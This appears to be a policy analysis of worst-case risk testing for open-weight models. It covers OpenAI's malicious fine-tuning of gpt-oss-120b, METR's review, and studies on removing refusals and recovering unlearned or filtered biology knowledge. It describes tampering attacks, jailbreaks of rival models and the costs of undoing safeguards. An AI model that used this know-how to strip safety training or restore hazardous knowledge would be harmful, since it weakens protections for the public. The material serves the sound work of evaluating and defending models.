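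The scores are now only of historical interest because the best models of late 2026 are far stronger, but the method is still the best worked example of the test that several frameworks only imply.

### Two questions and an imagined attacker

Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version. OpenAI had already told a US government agency that a rigorous assessment should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model, and it repeats this in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

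OpenAI first ran its usual tests on the default model, the version people would download, and found it below the High threshold in all three areas of the Preparedness Framework. It then asked two more questions:

1. Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
2. Would releasing it significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology?

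The first question is about the model's absolute capability, and the second is about its marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little after releasing the weights.

OpenAI assumes an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a large computing budget, for example a seven-figure sum in dollars. It also assumes that the attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This last assumption is weaker than it sounds, because such a budget would nearly be enough. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If the attacker can't train such a model, the main obstacle must therefore be expertise and data.

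This attacker is much stronger than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High biological capability, but could share the modified model with them.

The team left out the framework's third area, AI self-improvement. They reasoned that gpt-oss was not close to High there and that a little more training was unlikely to change this, since OpenAI had already trained the model on many software and research tasks. OpenAI did test the default model and a version without refusals on that kind of work. In a test of reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers, for instance, the gpt-oss models scored two points below o4-mini, a small hosted model. The team's reasoning is plausible, but it is a prediction that nobody tested, and malicious fine-tuning is meant to replace such predictions with measurements.

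The team also didn't fine-tune the smaller gpt-oss-20b. This seems a minor gap, because the larger model is generally more capable and still runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

### How the team trained the model

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. In the first step, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, which produced a helpful-only model. It refused almost none of these requests and lost little or no ability on general science questions.

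For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, using a mix of public and in-house questions. They also trained it to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, where early versions were furthest behind experts. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this material probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a command line and a web browser. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Solutions to many public challenges are online, so OpenAI blocked the websites that carried them. It published the method only in outline and did not release the fine-tuned weights.

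The main closed model in the comparison was o3, one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models at the time, which the company had rated below High. In biology, the team used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The team did not fine-tune these models, and tested them without web browsing in the main comparison. The team used jailbreaks to get answers from them on the one test where refusals mattered much.

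### Results in biology

OpenAI relied mainly on four tests. One has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. A second has long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release, and another AI model grades the answers. ProtocolQA contains 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for this study, has questions about errors in 52 protocols that experts had used themselves and that are not online.

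All figures below are percentages. The first column is the default model, and each of the next three adds one change to the previous column's model, so the fourth is the finished attack version.

| Test | Default model | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3 | Best open-weight rival | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 63 and 80 |
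| Long-form questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3) | About 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (R1) | 42 and 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (R1) | 36.4 |

Some tests have two human baselines. On the tacit knowledge test, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' most common answers taken together scored 80%. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42%. The other ProtocolQA baseline is 54%, which OpenAI calls a consensus score in the model card and Wallace and colleagues call the 80th percentile. The TroubleshootingBench baseline is the 80th percentile score among 12 scientists with PhDs.

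The default model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, a real case of the problem in the first section's invented example. Without refusals, and before any fine-tuning on biology, it scored 62.5%, about three times the expert baseline.

The specialist biology training made little difference. It added 4.6 points on the long-form questions, 2.6 on ProtocolQA, and about one point or less on the other two tests. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding browsing. For this model, testing a helpful-only version with a web browser would have produced nearly the same results as the full procedure, at much lower cost. But OpenAI could only learn this by running the full procedure, and it may not hold for a model with less prior training.

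The rise in the ProtocolQA score from 26.5% to 28.2% could also easily be chance, as could the drop to 22.5% after the team removed refusals. If each question counts as one independent pass or fail, a score near 28% on 108 questions has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The 11-point gap to o3 is less likely to be chance, and the gap to the experts is even less likely to be.

The team also tried to raise scores by having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer. This didn't help on the tacit-knowledge test, the only one they reported results for.

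The fine-tuned model and o3 were about equal on the tacit knowledge test, and o3 was clearly better at troubleshooting. Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model led by one point on tacit knowledge, but their chart shows o3 ahead by 1.2 points, and OpenAI's model card also ranks o3 first.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, checked the fine-tuned model with four further tests. On average, the model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual attacks on the model. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found the model less reliable than o3, with less depth in its answers.

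### Comparing it with other open-weight models

The fine-tuned model was the strongest open-weight model on both troubleshooting tests. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly behind Qwen3 on the long-form questions. Wallace and colleagues concluded that a release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

The comparison favors gpt-oss, since only it had the extra training and the browser. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, because a fairer test would probably have shrunk the lead. The version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed allows a fairer comparison, and it trails the best rival on three of the four tests, though by very little on ProtocolQA.

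The answer to the second question also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison and added Qwen3 and Kimi K2 when they came out during testing. R1 scored 68.7% on tacit knowledge, which would have put the fine-tuned gpt-oss seven points ahead of the other open-weight models. Adding Kimi K2 cut that lead to about one point.

### Results in hacking

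Fine-tuning improved hacking ability even less. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model's score was higher than the default model's by less than the margin of error, and it was three percentage points below o3's. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in twelve tries.

The team also used five "cyber ranges", emulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. No model completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved a scenario even with hints.

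Fine-tuning produced only a small gain on the hacking tasks, partly because the default model never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped either. The fine-tuned model didn't browse in 74% of its attempts and found helpful information in only 4%. Most failures came from weak general agent skills. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or gave up on promising approaches and guessed. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on 264 hacking exercises failed to fix habits that had persisted through OpenAI's much larger general training.

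OpenAI tried three other ways to raise gpt-oss's scores. It trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, had it choose the best of several possible next steps, and gave it more attempts. None raised scores by more than four points or brought the model level with o3.

To estimate how far extra tries could go, they fitted a curve to the results for the professional challenges:

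success after *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one try. The exponent *α* is included because a model that has failed once will often fail again in the same way. If *α* is 1, the tries are independent, as in the calculations in the section on Meta. The smaller *α* is, the less each further try helps. If *p* were 5%, for example, a model would reach a 75% chance of at least one success after about 27 independent tries, but would need about 240 tries if *α* were 0.6.

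For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 tries. Wallace and colleagues thought this many tries might be practical for a well-funded group looking for flaws in public code on its own machines, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. The estimate is rough because the team ran far fewer tries and extrapolated the curve.

### From the results to the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance open-weight models in biology. It released the weights in August. Chief executive Sam Altman had said in July that more safety tests were necessary, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

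Much of the argument depended on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, so it should be below High too. This works only if OpenAI rated o3 correctly, and there was little room for error. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, a hosted product from July 2025, as High in biology.

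The two troubleshooting tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, were decisive because the fine-tuned gpt-oss fell well short of the expert baselines on both. On the other two tests, it beat at least one of the expert baselines, and on the long-form questions it beat the experts easily. Anyone who thought the troubleshooting tests underrated the model, or that a novice could get troubleshooting help elsewhere, would have had much less reason to call it safe.

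Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, but that they were not making the final judgement on risk, which also depends on threat models and available safeguards. In the abstract of the later version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for ICLR 2026, they no longer mention the release decision and instead write that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release was limited.

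### METR's review of the method

Before it finished the experiments, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method. METR could recommend additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous capabilities. Its suggestions had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried out the method. METR and the other reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting that OpenAI says lasted an hour. METR gave its advice before it could see results for gpt-oss, which made the advice more useful because OpenAI could still change the experiment. METR later checked the published paper to see how OpenAI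 had responded to the advice, but it did not test the finished model itself.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | It corrected a version that had overstated performance, and tested all the models again. |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | It added practice in finding deliberate errors in protocols. |
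| Show how scores change with more computing power at test time | It published such plots. |
| State the attacker's assumed computing power, skill and data | It described the attacker in the paper. |
| Separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability | It reported results for a version with only the refusals removed. |
| Publish clear criteria for rating a model High, and justify them | It explained what ProtocolQA adds to the other tests, but did not publish the criteria. |

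METR made several suggestions about ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all four of OpenAI's earlier biology tests except that one. If OpenAI based its ratings on expert baselines, a flaw in ProtocolQA could change a model's rating. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols so that a model can't do well by remembering or looking up the answers. o3 scored below the experts on this test too.

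Without METR's advice on the training, OpenAI might have reported a low ProtocolQA score from a model that had not been trained on the skill. The final score was still low after the model had been trained on it, which is better evidence that the model was weak at the skill.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table lists eight. The difference probably comes from the last item in the table, which METR considers only partly addressed.

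### The undisclosed threshold

That last item is also METR's most serious criticism. OpenAI has not published what would qualify a model as High in biology, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. It told METR that it decides through a "holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. This is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, under which test results inform the decision but don't settle it.

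METR raised the point again after reading the published paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had set them in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. METR would prefer published thresholds that stay the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could update their thresholds, as long as they show them to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

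METR is right to press OpenAI on its criteria for withholding the weights. The fine-tuned model scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA and experts scored 54%, but an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have withheld the weights at 40%, at 54% or at no score on that test alone. OpenAI partly discloses its criteria in the model card, where it calls the expert score of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold", but it doesn't say how many such thresholds a model has to cross.

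A company that publishes a threshold can still depart from it, but has to explain why. This matters because OpenAI could reply that rigid criteria would be worse, since tests turn out to have flaws, as ProtocolQA did.

### Recommendations that OpenAI turned down

The outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It turned down three that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR says OpenAI at least partly addressed all of METR's urgent recommendations, so these three presumably came from the other reviewers.

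One suggestion was to apply "best-of-N" scaffolding, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best, to all the evaluations. OpenAI had already done this for some of them and expected little gain from doing it for the rest. Its hacking results support that expectation, but they are weak evidence about open-ended biology questions.

Another reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information and that larger changes to its criteria were out of scope. ProtocolQA was one of the two tests on which gpt-oss looked clearly weaker than experts, so dropping it could have affected the rating.

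The third recommendation was to measure what an attacker could do by combining a closed model with an open one, using the open model wherever the closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refuse the harmless-looking questions in most of its tests, so the exercise would reveal little about truly malicious tasks. That is a fair objection to using those tests, but it doesn't answer the underlying concern, since an attacker with a malicious task would run into refusals and could then turn to gpt-oss.

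### What METR did not judge

METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It wanted OpenAI to justify its thresholds clearly, but was not asked to judge whether the justifications were valid. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate reasons and publishes the result, which others could then misuse. OpenAI's threat model does not cover this case.

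METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to let OpenAI review and approve its text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but it removed a comparison of how the draft and published papers discussed the High thresholds, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether or how OpenAI revised that discussion, which covers the point METR criticised most.

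### What the experiment could not measure

OpenAI says it designed the biology tests to find the model's upper bound, but it says the hacking results are probably lower bounds. The biology results are probably lower bounds too, because anyone can keep working on the weights for years.

Later training methods are an obvious concern in hacking, because the model failed mostly through poor planning and tool use, and AI systems have since improved greatly at both. The best scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that the team used to decide when to stop training, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that by May 2026, GPT-5.5 was solving 71.4% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level challenges.

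Those gains came from new models, and it is unclear how many of them someone could transfer to gpt-oss, which uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time. Training gpt-oss on a stronger model's solutions did not work in 2025, but a stronger teacher model or a better method might work, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if one does.

Models have also improved at biology. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on SecureBio's virology test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Human experts average 22% on the original version of that test. A rating that used o3 as its baseline is therefore weak evidence of how much fine-tuning would add to a model at today's level.

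An attacker might also have better data than Wallace and colleagues, who describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete. The sets had plenty of cryptography puzzles, for example, but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also did not add back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may gain little by adding the filtered biology data back to gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two models performed about equally well in biology once the team had removed both models' refusals in the same way. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the datasets were only halved, and a model can learn most of a subject from half of the texts. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners had found thorough filtering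 to be a strong defence, which implies that missing knowledge can make a real difference. Wallace and colleagues themselves list further training on the filtered documents as a possible way to get more from the model.

Another gap is that the team mentions, but didn't test, ensembles with other language models and systems in which one agent delegates work to others. It tested only simple setups with a browser or a command line. Using a helpful-only o3 covers part of the risk from combining models, by showing what an attacker could do if o3 never refused. It doesn't cover an attacker who gives the innocent-looking parts of a task to a stronger hosted model, such as ChatGPT agent, and the rest to gpt-oss.

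OpenAI defines High biological capability by how much a model helps novices, but the study did not observe any novices. It relied mostly on harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon. A model's performance on them could understate how much it would help a novice, or overstate it, because the novice might still be unable to carry out the physical work.

### Since gpt-oss

OpenAI released two more open-weight models later in 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* reports that they are versions of the gpt-oss models fine-tuned to sort messages according to a safety policy written by the user. It is unclear whether OpenAI repeated the malicious fine-tuning on them.

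OpenAI had a reasonable case for not doing so. The Preparedness Framework's exception for fine-tuned versions of models below the High capability threshold would ordinarily cover the new models, and OpenAI had already fine-tuned the original gpt-oss as an attacker would. Anyone who wanted a dangerous model could also start from the original, which was already public, so the new models probably added little risk.

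A new and more capable open-weight model would be a much better test of whether OpenAI now regularly uses the method. But the releases OpenAI lists for September to November 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, are hosted products rather than open-weight models.

OpenAI has not clearly committed to repeating the study. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework predates it, and neither that version nor the companion document of May 2026 would require OpenAI to use a seven-figure budget, specialist data or outside reviewers for its next open-weight model. The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 would be a good place to set minimum requirements.

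Wallace and colleagues warned that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High capability. They thought developers would then need new protections, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and wider investment in society's defences against biological and other threats.

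## How much fine-tuning a test needs

OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, but neither its framework nor Meta's pledge to do capability training sets a minimum for fine-tuning. Independent experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how much test results depend on the budget, the dataset and the testers' skill.

### Recovering a capability and adding one

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a dangerous task by recovering a capability the model has but doesn't show, usually because it refuses, or by adding one it lacks.

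Training a model to comply with requests raises the share of questions it answers but not the accuracy of its answers. A helpful-only model is therefore often enough to measure the ability that refusals were hiding, but it can't show how accurate the model would become if it were trained on the subject. On the gpt-oss biology test where refusals mattered most, removing them raised the score far more than biology training did, but a model that knew less biology to begin with might gain much more from that training.

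A test that trains a model for compliance and skill together may not show how much each contributed to the score. Suppose two models each score 10% as released and 60% after the same fine-tuning, but with only their refusals removed, model A scores 58% and model B scores 20%. Anyone who can remove model A's refusals can get nearly the full 60%. To reach 60% with model B, an attacker would also need training data like the testers', though better data might raise the score well above that. A developer that reported only the 10% and 60% scores would hide this difference.

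After unlearning, a model may answer a question willingly but get it wrong, just like a model that never learned the subject. Removing refusals won't necessarily reveal the difference. To tell the two apart, testers have to train the model a little on the subject and see how fast the knowledge returns.

### Suppressed knowledge returns within a few steps

Che and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of biology relevant to weapons, which gave them 65 versions of the model to attack. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions designed as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model that guesses at random would score about 25%.

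The figures below are for the best version from each method, judged by how much it forgot and how well it kept its other abilities.

| Condition | WMDP-Bio score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| After unlearning | 24–32% |
| After the best attack using prompts alone | 27–39% |
| After the best attack on the weights or internal activations | 57–71% for seven methods, 36% for the eighth |

All the fine-tuning attacks took 16 training steps or fewer and used at most 128 examples. Each step updates the model's weights once, using a batch of examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, because the model could hardly have learned the subject from so few examples.

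The method that held the score to 36% also left the model struggling to write fluently. The low score is not much of a success, since a badly damaged model will fail most tests.

Training a model on unrelated text can help to tell suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* on models trained with and without dangerous biology material. In the models that had seen the material, the new training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. The models that had never seen it learned nothing about it. A developer could cheaply add such a run to its tests. If the model's score on dangerous knowledge jumps, the knowledge was there but suppressed. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because some methods of suppression may withstand the training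 better.

### Missing knowledge takes longer to add

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. It used unfiltered text for one model and removed documents that might contain dangerous biology for the others. The strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The paper then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the filtered-out biology for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens.

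The filtered models resisted this training far longer than models with defences added afterwards, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

That goes further than the experiment can support. The attack used only 0.055% as many tokens as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues write that it was not very large in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 and conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance up to the last step, so it is safer to treat $50 as the cost of their longest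 attack than of full recovery. Even so, $50 is far below OpenAI's seven-figure budget.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on an existing collection of papers from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that an attacker might need expert help and tens of thousands of dollars to assemble something comparable. They also say that little is known about how the effort put into a dataset affects what a model learns from it. A framework that limits only the testers' computing budget would therefore leave out what may be the largest cost.

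Maiwald and colleagues directly measured how much compute it takes to restore filtered-out knowledge, using models that work with protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses, and then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins. Matching the unfiltered model took less than 0.04 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations) for the two smallest models, 4.1 to 4.6 for one with 650 million parameters, and 14 to 24 for the largest. Fine-tuning even the largest cost less than $80. These figures leave out the work of finding the data, which is mostly public for proteins but might not be for other subjects.

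The computing power needed to undo the filter also depended on the test. At 3 billion parameters, the filtered model needed about a third as much to catch up on predicting the effects of mutations as it did on predicting the sequences themselves. A developer could report either figure.

### Better models learn withheld skills more cheaply

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) most directly compares recovering a skill with adding a new one. Marosi and Antal withheld the data for single skills from models of chess, web text and other material, and later returned it. Models that had never been taught how to respond to check in chess needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach a set level as models that had learned the skill and then lost it. The ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7 for a grammatical skill in web text, because the removal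 methods had not fully erased that skill.

A model that has never been taught a skill can already have part of it. Marosi and Antal trained some chess models only on games in which no check occurs, then tested them on positions with a first check. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the player's actual move first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with normal training. They had learned most of what makes a good reply from other positions, though they put much of their probability on illegal moves.

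In a larger experiment, Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion parameters on text from which they had removed 97% of the material on the programming language Rust. When they resumed training on the unfiltered text, the model closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens an unfiltered model had needed to get that far from scratch. At first, 18% of the Rust programs it wrote compiled, against 45% for the unfiltered model. After extra training equal to 13% of the original run, the figures were 37% and 41%.

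Training the *Deep Ignorance* model for an extra 13% would take about 72 billion tokens, more than 230 times as many as the longest attack in that study. At Maiwald and colleagues' rate of $50 for 305 million tokens, it would cost about $12,000. This estimate is rough, and the rate comes from training on Rust rather than biology, but it is far below the budget OpenAI assumed.

Marosi and Antal also found that adding a skill became cheaper as a model improved at everything else. Suppose a tester wants a filtered model to reach a certain level of skill. Let *s* be how far a model of the same size and general ability, trained on the full data, already exceeds that level, measured in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For web text, their results give approximately:

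data needed, as a share of learning the skill from scratch = 24% × 10^(−0.91*s*)

If the target is 50% and the model with the full data scores 73%, *s* is about 1 and the filtered model needs about 3% of the data. If the model with the full data scores 88%, *s* is about 2 and the filtered model needs about 0.4% of the data.

The filtered model's own score was a much worse predictor. Among models that scored near the bottom, *s* correctly predicted which of two would need less fine-tuning data in 85% of pairs, while their scores did so in 53%, barely better than chance. Two filtered models could therefore both fail a biology test completely, even if one needed ten times as much data as the other to pass it. To detect that difference, the developer would have to fine-tune them or, at far greater expense, train a second model without the filter.

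If the relation holds for dangerous knowledge, a fixed training budget will also go out of date. An amount of data that added little to one year's model might be enough for the next year's, even if the developer filtered both in the same way. Nobody has shown this for biology, and Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models took more training to recover. This conflicts with Marosi and Antal's result less than it seems to, because Maiwald and colleagues trained each filtered model until it matched an unfiltered one of the same size. The larger unfiltered models were much better, so the target rose with size. Marosi and Antal mostly used a fixed target. A framework's capability threshold is also fixed, so their measure is closer to what a developer needs to know.

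A model trained on filtered data can still answer questions using a document it is given, so documents can partly replace training. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking made models worse at using such documents, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a document together. A test without search tools or documents could therefore underestimate what a user would get from a model trained on filtered data.

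### Refusal tests depend on effort too

Removing refusals takes few resources, but the result depends on how hard the testers try. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models with nine types of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, they searched over 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models, including five with special defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

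Hossain and colleagues also compared a strong attack with a deliberately weak one, limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Under the weak attack, adjusting a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the strong attack, every defended model in the comparison scored at least 0.82. A developer that ran only the weak attack could truthfully report that its safeguards had withstood fine-tuning.

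One type of attack produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who used only that type would have underestimated the other seven.

More fine-tuning can make a test worse. When Hossain and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to maximise the harmfulness score, its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with dangerous requests but may be too damaged to help with them. For their main results, they accepted only attacks that lowered a model's score on that test by at most a tenth of its original value. Capability tests need a similar check, because clumsy fine-tuning could make a dangerous model look safe by damaging its general abilities.

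The study's harmfulness score doesn't measure whether convincing answers are correct, and the study didn't include models with filtered training data. It is good evidence about refusals, but weak evidence about how much skill an attacker could add to a model.

### What a repeatable test would have to specify

In the March 2026 review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue that fully assessing an open-weight model means testing it under the modifications people could make. Besides fine-tuning, they list steering a model's internal activations, editing or pruning its weights, merging it with other models, compressing it and distilling it. They know of no toolkit that covers them all.

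They also find no standard procedure for the tests. Researchers measure an attacker's effort in tokens, steps, computing power or human work. Results change with the training settings and the dataset's contents, and nobody knows which attacks a tester must run and which are redundant. The review examined ten of the most downloaded language-model families released in 2025, and only gpt-oss came with a published tampering test. The other developers may have run tests without reporting them. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about the review, Casper describes "a big adoption gap" and says researchers aren't sure which tests are best. He also worked on three of the experiments described above, so the evidence comes from a fairly small group of people, although Marosi and Antal worked separately.

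The number of steps alone is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning a test used, because the number of tokens per step varies. Maiwald and colleagues used about eight times as many tokens per step as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*, so their 5,000 steps covered about four times as much text as the 10,000 steps in that paper. The total number of tokens is a better measure. When Marosi and Antal made their batches four times smaller, the model needed 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps but only 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens.

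For two teams to run the same test, a framework would have to settle at least the following.

| What to specify | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Starting version | Refusals, unlearning and filtering respond differently to training. |
| Purpose of the training | Separate scores after compliance training and subject training show what the testers recovered and what they added. |
| Data | Its subject, size, quality and cost affect how much the model can learn. |
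| Amount of training | Tokens and computing power allow comparisons that steps alone do not. |
| Number of configurations tried | Hossain and colleagues tried 40 for each attack. A single attempt may miss the worst result. |
| Types of tampering | The strongest attack differs between models. |
| Permitted loss of general ability | Without a limit, testers may end up measuring a broken model. |
| Tools and documents | A filtered model may answer well if it can look things up. |
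| Questions and scoring | On the full WMDP-Bio test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. |
| Testers' skill and time | Two teams with the same budget may get very different results. |
| Stopping rule | A model may still be improving when the budget runs out. |

As an example with invented numbers, a rule for subject training might call for a particular set of 300 million tokens, 40 configurations and up to $200,000 of computing power. The testers would allow web search and ten tries per question, and would keep the highest score from any version that had lost no more than a tenth of its general ability. Another team could repeat this test or object that the budget was too small, but could do neither if the rule were only a promise to "fine-tune the model".

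The dataset is the hardest part to share, since a developer can't responsibly publish material that teaches weapons work. The developer could publish the dataset's size, cost and general coverage, and give the dataset to a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which could then run the same test on other developers' models.

The stopping rule may matter as much as the budget. Suppose two models both score 50% after 100 million tokens, and the threshold is 60%. One has scored 50% since 10 million tokens, while the other has gained five points each time the testers doubled the data. If that continued, the second model would reach the threshold at 400 million tokens. The final scores alone would make the models look equally safe, so a developer should publish the scores from throughout training and keep training while they are clearly rising.

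## What Meta tested before its own open releases

Since September 2025, Meta has published the weights of at least three language models: Code World Model, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. Its tests of Code World Model did not include malicious fine-tuning, and it didn't mention malicious fine-tuning in Muse Glimmer's model card or Muse Spark Open's announcement. Between the first and last of these releases, Meta also released two hosted models, Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1. Their tests are relevant here because Meta built Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open from the same family.

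According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta's commitment to open weights became less clear over the year before August 2026 as it mixed open releases with proprietary ones.

| Model | Release | Risk before safeguards | Version tested for dangerous capabilities | Malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | Open, September 2025 | Moderate | The released model | Left out |
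| Muse Spark | Hosted, April 2026 | High in chemistry and biology | The model without filters, and a helpful-only version | Left out |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Hosted, July 2026 | High in chemistry and biology, and possibly in cybersecurity | A helpful-only version | None described; Meta reused the Muse Spark method |
| Muse Glimmer | Open, August 2026 | Moderate or lower, with two of three ratings inferred | Not stated in the model card | Not mentioned in the model card |
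| Muse Spark Open | Open, October 2026 | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Not mentioned in the announcement |

### Code World Model

Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and is designed to write code and reason about it. Its technical report, *CWM* (2025), describes it as better than other open-weight models of similar size on software engineering tests. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) explains the decision to publish the model.

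Meta's first framework, which was in force at the time, didn't commit the company to any fine-tuning by testers. A model of this size also probably didn't count as Frontier AI under the framework's glossary. Meta therefore seems to have tested the model more than the framework required.

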